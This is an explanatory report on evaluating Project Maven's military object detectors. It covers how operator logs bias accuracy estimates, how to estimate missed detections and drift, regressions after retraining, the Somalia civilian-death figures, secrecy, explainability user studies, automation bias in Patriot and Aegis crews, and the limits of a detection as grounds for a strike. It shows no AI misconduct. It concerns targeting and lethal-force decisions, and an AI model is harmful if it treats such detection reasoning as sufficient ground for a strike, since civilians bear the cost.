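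Operators' corrections are a biased sample of a model's errors, so they are not a reliable substitute for ground truth. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. Half of the errors are obvious, such as a box on a shed, and half are subtle, such as a box on a bus that looks like a truck. If operators reject 90% of the obvious errors, 20% of the subtle ones and none of the correct boxes, they reject 180 + 40 = 220 boxes. Precision calculated from the log would be 78%, although the real figure is 60%.

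If the programmer trains the model on this log, the problem gets worse. The 220 rejected boxes mostly teach the model about sheds. The 180 wrong boxes that operators accepted are labelled as confirmed trucks, and 160 of them are the subtle errors that training most needs to correct. So an accepted box is a poor training label unless someone has checked it separately.

Speed adds to the bias. An officer quoted in Kraus described agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven Smart System went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained large language models, and the ability to cross-check them is eroding. A log from such a day records how often people clicked "accept", which may be a poor measure of how often the software was right.

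Operators who distrust a model can bias the record of its performance by switching it off. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that soldiers switched off Maven's models when they noticed a fall in accuracy. That protects the mission, but if a crew always switches a model off in snow, the logs will contain no results from snow. The programmer needs a record of when the crew switched it off and why.

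### Estimating what the software missed

Reviewers can estimate how much the software misses by watching a random sample of the footage in which it marked nothing. Suppose a unit records 500 hours of video in a month, or 180,000 ten-second clips. The software reports a truck in 6,000 of them, and a check confirms 4,500. Reviewers then watch a random 1,000 of the 174,000 unmarked clips, which takes just under three hours, and find a truck in 12. This suggests that the software missed trucks in about 2,100 clips.

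The estimated number of missed clips is

174,000 × 12/1,000 = 2,088

and the estimated recall, counted in clips, is

4,500 / (4,500 + 2,088) = 68%

The estimate rests on only 12 misses, so the margin of error is wide. The true share of missed clips could be between about 0.6% and 2.1%, which puts recall between 55% and 81%. The unit still knows far more than it did before, because its ordinary records are compatible with any level of recall.

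Reviewers will probably stop paying attention if they expect every clip to be empty, so the person running the check should mix in clips that contain known trucks, hide the boxes, and not tell the reviewers which clips are which. The known trucks also make it possible to measure how many trucks the reviewers miss. If they notice only 80% of the known trucks, the 12 they found were probably out of about 15, which lowers the estimate of recall to 63%.

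A better sample uses scores that the operator never sees. Most detectors produce many weak candidates below the threshold, and a missed truck is more likely to be in a clip that has one. Suppose the reviewers divide the 1,000 clips equally between those with and without a weak candidate:

| Clips without a box | Number | Reviewed | Trucks found | Estimated misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
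| With a weak candidate | 14,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,400 |
| With no candidate | 160,000 | 500 | 1 | 320 |
| All | 174,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 1,720 |

The typical error of the estimate falls from about 600 clips to about 370 for the same three hours of work. The estimate has to weight each group by its size. Dividing 51 by 1,000 and multiplying by 174,000 would give almost 8,900 misses, about five times too many. The method also works only if the software saves candidates below the threshold, so it can't be used with a system that stores only the boxes shown on the screen.

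The first sample can still miss rare objects. If its reviewers find no missile launchers in their 1,000 clips, as many as 520 of the 174,000 could still contain one. A unit would do better to look for missed launchers in footage from places where other evidence, such as an intercepted radio signal, later showed that a launcher had been present. Those clips aren't a random sample, so they can reveal misses but can't give a reliable miss rate.

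### Drift

Manson told Texas Public Radio that algorithms tend to become "less right" over time, which she called algorithmic drift. A detector's weights stay fixed after training, so it will draw practically the same boxes on the same frame in five years as it does today. Its accuracy falls because the images change, for example when winter comes, the enemy buys different trucks, or a new camera compresses the video more heavily.

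Users may be the first to notice when a model's performance drops. Soldiers told Probasco that one model had got worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. At sea, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking if the boat has only one camera.

Software can monitor a detector for drift by tracking the number of boxes per flight hour, the average score and the share of boxes that operators reject. None of these measures can confirm drift alone. If the number of truck boxes halves, the detector may be missing more trucks, or there may be fewer trucks on the road. Reviewing a random sample of unmarked clips can distinguish the two, because the share that contain a truck rises only if the detector is missing more of them.

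Rerunning stored clips through the whole system helps to show why its performance in the field has changed. If the software gives the same results on those clips as it did before, the cause lies in the new footage. Otherwise, something in the software has changed, perhaps a video decoder that nobody thought of as part of the model.

### Retraining for Ukraine

The usual remedy for drift is to train the model further on new images. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in early 2022 US forces gathered more satellite imagery and asked Microsoft, Amazon and others to retrain their models overnight, using pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores began to recover, but this took time, which is a problem because an army needs its software most in the first days of a war.

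A model trained on pictures of a single column could learn that tanks come in lines on roads, which is the kind of shortcut an audit looks for. It is not known whether that happened. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's team selected about two dozen models from more than 1,500 for use in Ukraine.

Retraining also requires correct labels, and a model may need 10,000 labelled images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms did better, though their results varied. Manson told The Wire China that labelling still causes problems.

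### When an update breaks something

A regression is a case that an old version of the software handled correctly and a new version gets wrong. Retraining can easily cause one. If the new images are mostly of tanks in snow, the training program may change weights that the model used to recognise tanker trucks at dusk. Programmers therefore mix old images in with the new ones, but this can only protect the cases for which they have kept images.

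A frozen test set, a collection of labelled clips that nobody uses for training, reveals regressions if the tester compares the two versions clip by clip. Here is an invented result for 1,000 clips that each contain a truck:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version finds it | 760 | 40 |
| Old version misses it | 80 | 120 |

Recall has risen from 80% to 84%. The two versions disagree on 120 clips, and the updated version is right on 80 of them. If the update had made no real difference, each version should be right on about 60, give or take 11. A split of 80 to 40 is very unlikely to be luck, so the update is better on average.

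The tester then looks at the 40 clips that the new version lost. Suppose 30 of them show tanker trucks at dusk. The test set has 50 such clips, and the new version finds the tankers in 14 of them, down from 42. A crew that has spent a year learning that the software is good at spotting tankers will wrongly assume that a road at dusk is empty when the software marks nothing on it. For that crew, the update may be worse than no update despite its better average, at least until somebody tells them about the drop.

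A frozen test set gradually goes out of date. One from 2020 might have no clips of snow or turretless tanks. The tester can add a new set each season and run every version of the model on all the sets, so that an improvement on this winter's clips doesn't hide a decline on last summer's.

In a side-by-side run, the new version analyses live video in the background while operators see only the old version's boxes. This can expose the new version to conditions that nobody has filmed for a test set. The software saves every disagreement between the two versions, and people check a random sample. A few weeks of this can reveal a problem before anyone relies on the update. If both versions miss a truck, there is no disagreement to save, so the random review of unmarked footage is still necessary.

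To trace a failure, investigators need a log of the model version, the threshold, every candidate detection with its score, the sensor settings and what the operator did. Without the version number, an investigator may test the current model and conclude that the error could not have happened. Logging a hundred candidates per frame, at 20 bytes each and 30 frames a second, takes about 216 megabytes an hour, usually much less than the video.

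Maven has parts of such a process. Its developers worked in 90-day cycles with the 18th Airborne Corps, and Probasco reports that a separate company, MORSE Corporation, handled continuous testing. The programme sometimes gave several vendors the same task to compare their approaches. It is not public whether the corps measures each round on the same footage as the last. If the footage changes, scores could rise because the model improved or because the exercise was easier.

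### Civilian deaths in Somalia

On 18 November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars, published an analysis by Namir Shabibi of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. It found that reported civilian deaths rose, and no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the figures:

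| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike therefore rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in the number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians changed from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

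The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when, according to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This lifted earlier restrictions, including the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. The dates don't separate the causes either, because the "before" period includes about nine months after the March decision.

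Maven may also have played no part in many of the later strikes, since the special operators disconnected it early on. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, notes that the number of US strikes Maven's models aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes in any country used AI. But the increase in strikes is still relevant to judging Maven, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, it could have led to more deaths even if the number per strike did not change.

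Isolating the software's effect would require comparing strikes with and without it under the same rules. Suppose civilians came to harm in 14% of strikes at each of two bases before Maven, and afterwards the share was 20% at the base that received it and 19% at the one that didn't. If the bases were otherwise alike, Maven could account for at most about one percentage point of the six-point increase. Nobody outside the government can make this comparison for Somalia, so the lack of evidence that Maven reduced harm does not show that it failed to. According to the analysis, other factors also contributed to the deaths.

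Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and their article includes no response from the Pentagon. Elsewhere, in DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, the Army's V Corps credits Maven with sparing analysts hours of watching video and with faster, better decisions. In 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. Maven was not used in the strike, and a member of its team later argued that the victims would be alive if AI had reached drone cameras sooner. That is possible, since the software might have spotted something the crew missed, but it is as hard to test as the opposite claim about Somalia.

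The military and outside monitors also disagree about civilian deaths. The Intercept reported in 2019 that the military had dismissed reports of civilian casualties in Somalia as "not credible" without fully explaining why. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars had by early 2020 identified 61 events since 2007 in which US action allegedly harmed civilians. In 31 of them, US Africa Command had confirmed the harm or Airwars had at least two credible sources for it.

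### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

Maven's budget is classified, and for years the programme has been exempt from requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Kraus says the exemption began soon after the 2018 protests at Google over the company's work on Maven. Outsiders therefore can't see how much of the budget goes to testing, read test reports, find out which version was running on a given day, or learn whether anyone has reviewed unmarked footage for misses.

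Information about the results of strikes has also become scarcer. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing*, counts 106 strikes that Africa Command had acknowledged in Somalia by 3 December 2026. In 2025, the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. A researcher repeating the Somalia analysis for this year would have neither the military's count of the dead nor a list of the strikes that used Maven.

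The need to hide a model's weaknesses from an enemy justifies some of this secrecy, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold information about old versions no longer in use, or the number of strikes in 2018 in which Maven played a part. The Pentagon could also state whether an independent team samples the model's misses, and how often, without publishing the results.

The public record consists mostly of what participants chose to tell a reporter. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews and included many unflattering details, but Kraus suggests she may sometimes have been given a curated view. The book also gives percentages without the footage, the number of trials or the definition of a correct detection, so readers cannot recalculate them.

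Secrecy affects the programmers too. Manson told The Wire China that even companies willing to work for the Pentagon don't get to know exactly how it uses their technology. The engineers who went on exercises and deployments with the 18th Airborne Corps could watch soldiers use the software and ask what went wrong, but a programmer without that access may never see the frame that the model got wrong.

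Some people inside the government can examine more. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed Maven in a 2022 report. According to Probasco, the report praised how the team monitored and managed its contracts and recommended that it document its processes better. The review concerned contract management, which can be sound even when the model misses most of the tanks in snow.

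## Measuring whether explanations improve operators' judgement

Some operators disconnected the first Maven models, and others have approved the software's detections one after another. Either response can be right or wrong, depending on how accurate the detections are. An operator's trust in a detector is well placed if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A heat map, a list of features or a written reason is useful to an operator only if it helps them do this more reliably. Testing that requires an experiment with people, not just a check of the explanation against the model, because an operator may misread an accurate explanation or have no time to read it.

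### Why more trust is not enough

Suppose an operator checks 100 detections, of which 80 are right, and later checks 100 similar ones with explanations beside them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right detections accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong detections accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong detections rejected (of 20) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 82 | 81 |

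The operator now accepts 97 detections instead of 90, and would probably report trusting the detector more. But the number of correct judgements has fallen by one, and accepting every detection without looking would have produced 80 correct judgements. The operator wrongly rejects three fewer real trucks and wrongly accepts four more sheds and buses. That might be acceptable in a search, but not when a detection could lead to a strike.

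A simple measure of well-placed trust is the share of correct detections an operator accepts minus the share of wrong ones they accept. Here it falls from 25 percentage points (95% − 70%) to about 9 (99% − 90%). An operator who accepts everything scores zero, as does one who decides by coin toss, on average. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compares several ways of presenting AI advice, measures reliance in much the same way.

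Researchers can learn more if they record the operator's own judgement before showing the detector's. They can then look only at the cases where the two disagree:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where only the person was right

Suppose an analyst and a detector disagree on 40 clips. The detector is right on 25, and the analyst switches to its answer on 15 of those, or 60%. The analyst is right on the other 15 and keeps the right answer on 6, or 40%. The detector's advice has therefore corrected 15 of the analyst's answers and made 9 wrong. A questionnaire about trust would not show those 9 errors. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses these two percentages for people handling alerts about network intrusions on drones, and treats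 a fall in the second as a possible sign of over-reliance.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to make AI systems explain themselves to their users. The plan, which Gunning (2016) presented to possible bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, covered the psychology of explanation as well as the software.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an intelligence analyst as one of the intended users. Software searches huge collections of video and other material and recommends items to the analyst, but many are false alarms. The analyst has to decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue further. In the paper's example, the software picks out two trucks being loaded and explains why it chose them.

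Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology. The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, planned to have people do the same task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional system that could not explain itself. The last comparison matters because an explainable model may be less accurate than a conventional one. If so, the explanations would have to improve people's judgement enough to make up for the model's extra mistakes.

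The programme's managers and its lead evaluator, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), reviewed the results in Applied AI Letters. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked alone, many through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Most of the evidence therefore probably comes from people who had never worked in intelligence.

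The psychology team originally planned to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results. This proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. A computational model might have let programmers estimate whether an explanation would help before recruiting anyone to try it. Without one, each new kind of explanation needs its own user study.

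DARPA had also intended the teams to work on common problems, but the evaluators decided it would be more useful to cover many different ones. As a result, nobody can rank the methods, since one team's explanations may have done better only because its task was easier.

Gunning and colleagues conclude that no solution is universal because different users need different explanations. A programmer with a week to repair a detector can use a set of heat maps that would only delay an analyst with 30 seconds. The researchers also found that training a system to produce explanations sometimes improved its performance, which is some evidence against the programme's starting assumption that explainable models must be less accurate.

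### A test with cooking videos

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the programme's video studies. The researchers recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers to answer yes-or-no questions about kitchen videos, such as whether the person cut the orange on the plate. A neural network labelled the actions, objects and places in each frame. A second, more readable model combined these labels over time and answered the question.

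The explanation marked the relevant stretches of video on the timeline. It also gave a score for each action, object and place, and listed the three likeliest combinations. The workers were divided into four groups of 40:

- one group had the video but no AI
- one group also saw the AI's answer
- one group saw the answer and its real explanation
- one group saw the answer with an explanation that the AI had produced for a different question

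Each person answered 20 questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. After each question, participants learned the right answer.

People with real explanations made the fewest errors. They were also faster than those who saw only the answer and those without AI. Seeing only the answer was not significantly better than having no AI. People with mismatched explanations made more errors than either of these last two groups, although they worked faster than those who saw only the answer. They also agreed with the AI less often than anyone else, so they were dismissing right answers because the explanations made no sense, rather than trusting the AI too much.

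Participants then predicted the AI's answers to 20 new questions. The groups did about equally well, so there was no sign that real explanations had taught people when the AI would fail. Nourani and colleagues suspect that participants had seen too few of the AI's mistakes to learn a pattern.

The real explanations probably helped because they showed people which part of the video to watch. People could then check the answer themselves without knowing much about the model. An explanation that took a drone operator to the two seconds in which a gun barrel was visible might help in the same way, but it would help much less if the video was too blurred to show a barrel. The cooking videos were also easy to interpret, and participants could take as long as they liked.

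### Why so few studies use analysts

The number of people required is one reason why researchers turn to online volunteers. Suppose they want to know whether explanations raise the share of correct judgements from 82% to 87%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

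With p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.87, n is about 818 judgements per group. That assumes the judgements are independent, but one analyst's judgements are correlated, as frames from one clip are. If each analyst judges 40 clips and the correlation between an analyst's judgements is 0.05, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95, to about 2,400 per group. That requires 60 analysts with explanations and 60 without.

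Few units could spare 120 analysts. Having each analyst work both with and without explanations reduces the number needed, but practice in the first half can affect results in the second. Online volunteers are cheap and plentiful, but they don't know what a launcher looks like, and their mistakes have no consequences for them or anyone else.

### Explanations that persuade without helping

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Nourani and colleagues describe two studies of how explanations affect reliance. In the first, by Bussone and colleagues, software suggested medical diagnoses. Fuller explanations increased users' trust but could also lead them to rely on the software too much, while sparser ones led them to rely too much on themselves. In the second, by Schaffer and colleagues, explanations helped people who knew little about the task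 but led those who knew it well into automation bias, so experience may protect people less than one would hope.

Part of the effect may be unrelated to the explanation's content. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that people tend to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and that even AI experts placed unwarranted faith in numbers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people answers from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a concern for systems like Maven Smart System, which now include language models that can write a fluent paragraph about a detection.

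*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading visual cues often influenced people more than errors in text, and a wrong picture paired with wrong text could doubly mislead them. People were more likely to question the AI when the picture and text conflicted. A heat map and a sentence about a "raised rail" might both come from the same mistaken detection, so an operator should not treat their agreement as additional evidence.

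*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. Participants first answered on their own, then saw the prediction, and finally saw an explanation. Accuracy after the explanation was 48.8%, no better than after the prediction alone, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. An operator who became more confident in this way might be less likely to ask for a second sensor, although their judgement was no more reliable.

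Other explanations did help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. As with the cooking videos, people could check the evidence cited. For a drone operator, "barrel visible above the cab at 14:02:10" is probably more useful than "vehicle shape consistent with a launcher", because the operator can look for the barrel and reject the detection if it isn't there.

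### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. It can lead an operator to accept a detector's labelling of a bus as a truck, or to assume that a road is empty because the detector has marked nothing on it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

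In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both on 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

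The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but the figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so the fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgement or just more reluctance to take advice.

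They also argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military personnel who do this kind of work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

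| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The middle two rows are shares of all rounds with AI advice. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and is adjusted for age, sex, skill in practice rounds, knowledge of AI and views on it.

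On this measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also changed their answers less often, whether the advice came from an AI or a person, which would reduce this kind of error even if they were no better at recognising bad advice. They were much better at the task, too, identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

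The 44% and 45% probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, making 1,180 rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519. The table has 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as having rejected right advice.

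The cadets did respond to information about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. For the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so using it could not improve anyone's score. The cadets' response is still encouraging for the use of test results in the field, where a well-tested model should be right more often.

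None of these participants watched video or saw an explanation. The experiment also couldn't measure the kind of automation bias in which people miss something because the machine gave no alert. This gap is serious because a detector's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms.

### Patriot and Aegis

How much operators tend to trust a system also depends on what their organisation orders and rewards. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two air-defence systems that work in similar ways, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify threats automatically, and can fire without human action if the crew selects that mode.

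The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Reviewers later criticised the training for relying on rote drills instead of practising judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so even though the identification was wrong.

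The Navy tended to trust its sailors over their equipment. Several qualified people take part in identifying a radar contact on an Aegis ship, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of one such ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew, who were already fighting Iranian boats and expecting an attack, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing.

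These disasters show that a person's approval is a weak safeguard if training and orders encourage them to approve, and that telling people to be sceptical can lead them to reject a correct identification. There are too few disasters to show which arrangement is safer, especially since the two services face different threats.

The officer in Katrina Manson's book who described accepting Maven's conclusions in rapid succession may have been in a similar position to the Patriot crews. Speed alone doesn't prove automation bias. If 98 of 100 detections were right, accepting nearly all of them would be correct. A tester could check for automation bias by adding known errors to a training queue and counting how many the officer accepts. But a fast pace leaves little time to question each conclusion. At the reported 5,000 targets a day, spending 30 seconds on each would take almost 42 hours, or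 more than five eight-hour shifts without a break.

### Telling operators where the detector fails

One remedy is to show operators the conditions in which the detector does badly. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people made better decisions when shown where and why an AI might fail than when given general explanations of its reasoning. For a drone operator, the warning might be a line copied from the model card, such as "found 10 of 50 vehicles under netting".

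Operators will probably stop reading a warning that appears beside every box. If the aircraft records the condition that a warning is about, the software can show the warning only when that condition is present. For example, it can show a warning about steep angles only when the camera is looking steeply down.

The model's confidence score is another possible warning. In *Engaging with AI*, showing the score helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Written explanations, visual explanations and asking people to reflect on their own confidence had no significant effect. Earlier evidence on interventions such as displaying AI confidence was mixed, according to *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025).

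Whether showing confidence scores helps operators depends largely on whether the scores are calibrated. If a program shows 90% but is right only a quarter of the time, as apparently happened with the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program, displaying the score makes operators' judgement worse. In a new region, telling operators that nobody has tested the detector there is more useful than showing them a precise but unreliable percentage.

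### Asking for the operator's judgement first

An interface can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, or design that makes users think before they accept advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance.

Answering first doesn't fully prevent over-reliance on the AI. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did so, and members of the public still had an estimated 18% chance of following the AI when it was wrong. Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. This protects confident operators when they are right but makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

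The detector is supposed to save the operator from watching everything, so the operator can't judge the whole video before seeing its output. A compromise is to show the box without its label. The operator names the marked vehicle and only then sees that the detector labelled it a launcher. This keeps the help with searching, but the operator's opinion is only partly independent because the box shows that the detector found something there.

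Another option is to divide the question into smaller parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items about which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's top two answers clearly raised their accuracy on the 46 items the AI had got right, but did not meaningfully raise it on the 76 it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. An operator looking at a suspected launcher could say how many axles the vehicle has and whether there is a rail on the back before the software reveals its label. These steps take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for detections that could lead to a strike.

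### Practice with feedback

Practice can teach operators what the detector's mistakes look like if someone knows the right answers, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. In the nine-country experiment, participants were about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice for each additional practice round they got right. But everyone had the same five practice rounds, so the experiment can't show what effect practice itself had. In the cooking study, participants received feedback on all 20 questions, and explanations still did not make them better at predicting the AI's answers.

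Twenty examples are probably too few. If a detector mistakes a bus for a truck once in every 50 detections, an operator needs to see about 500 detections to see ten such mistakes. An instructor can reduce that number by including a higher proportion of mistakes, but operators may then think the detector is worse than it is. The instructor should also tell them how often each kind of mistake occurs in ordinary use.

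Choosing too many successes is probably the more common danger, because a demonstration usually shows a system at its best. According to the survey of user studies, people who saw a system's strengths early were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tried to create a false first impression by telling participants that an AI was 85% accurate and picking practice examples to match, although the AI was right on only 66.5% of the test set. A vendor who demonstrates a detector on clear desert footage could give a similar false impression without meaning to.

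Practice also goes out of date when the software changes. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after Boeing added new flight-control software without explaining it well to pilots. CSET recommends setting standards for what users must understand and requiring new qualifications after an upgrade where necessary. For a retrained detector, a reasonable minimum would be a short session on the clips that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

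### Letting operators correct the model

Operators might judge a detector better if they could change its behaviour. Gunning and colleagues describe an "intriguing" result from the University of California, Berkeley, in which letting users give a system advice increased their trust more than explanations did. But this does not show that the users became better at spotting mistakes, because people can trust a system more while judging it less accurately, as in the example of the 100 detections.

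Corrections can also damage a model. Nourani and colleagues warn that users who distrust a system may "correct" answers that were right. Suppose 80 of 100 detections are right, and a distrustful operator rejects 20 of those along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Twenty of the 35 corrections are mistaken, so a programmer who retrains the detector on them gives it more wrong labels than right ones. Someone else therefore has to check the detections that operators reject as well as the ones they accept.

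## Deciding how much weight a machine detection can bear in a strike

At best, a detection establishes that an object of a certain type was in a certain place at a certain moment. Before attacking it, a commander has to establish that it is a lawful target and will still be one when the weapon arrives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A van looks the same from above after its cargo changes from rockets to food, so detecting the van does not establish that it is still a lawful target.

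| Question before a strike | What a detector contributes |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a vehicle here? | A direct answer, with an error rate that testers can measure |
| Is it the vehicle someone reported earlier? | Some help, if the tracker followed it without a break |
| What are people using it for now? | Little, unless a weapon is visible |
| Are there civilians in it or nearby? | A count of people in the open, but not of those under a roof |
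| Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive? | Only the count above |

Improving the detector mainly helps establish whether an object is a vehicle, and does less to establish whose it is. Suppose the detector's "vehicle" label is right 95% of the time, and 70% of the vehicles in the area belong to an armed group. The chance that a detection marks one of the group's vehicles is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. Raising the label's accuracy to 99% increases this to 69.3%. If the label stayed at 95% but better intelligence about who drives there picked out vehicles of which 90% belong to the group, the chance for those vehicles would be 85.5%.

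### Barisha: a correct label and a disputed strike

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

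The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Shabibi writes that Maven's part in the operation became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. The survivor and the reporters who covered the case before then would have had no reason to ask about the software.

If this account is right, the detector did its job, since there was a vehicle on the road. People judged it to be hostile. The detection could hardly support that judgement, as a simple calculation shows:

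odds of hostile after detection = odds before × P(detection if hostile) / P(detection if civilian)

A detector that finds 90% of hostile vehicles and 90% of civilian ones multiplies the odds by 1. If one vehicle in 20 on that road carries fighters, the odds are 1 to 19 before the detection and 1 to 19 after it, even if the confidence score for "vehicle" is 0.99. Other evidence can change the odds. Suppose 80% of fighters' vehicles head towards a raid, and so do 40% of civilian ones because the road leads there. A vehicle heading that way then has odds of 2 to 19, which is still less than a 10% chance of being hostile. (These numbers are invented, and the commander may have had evidence that is not public.)

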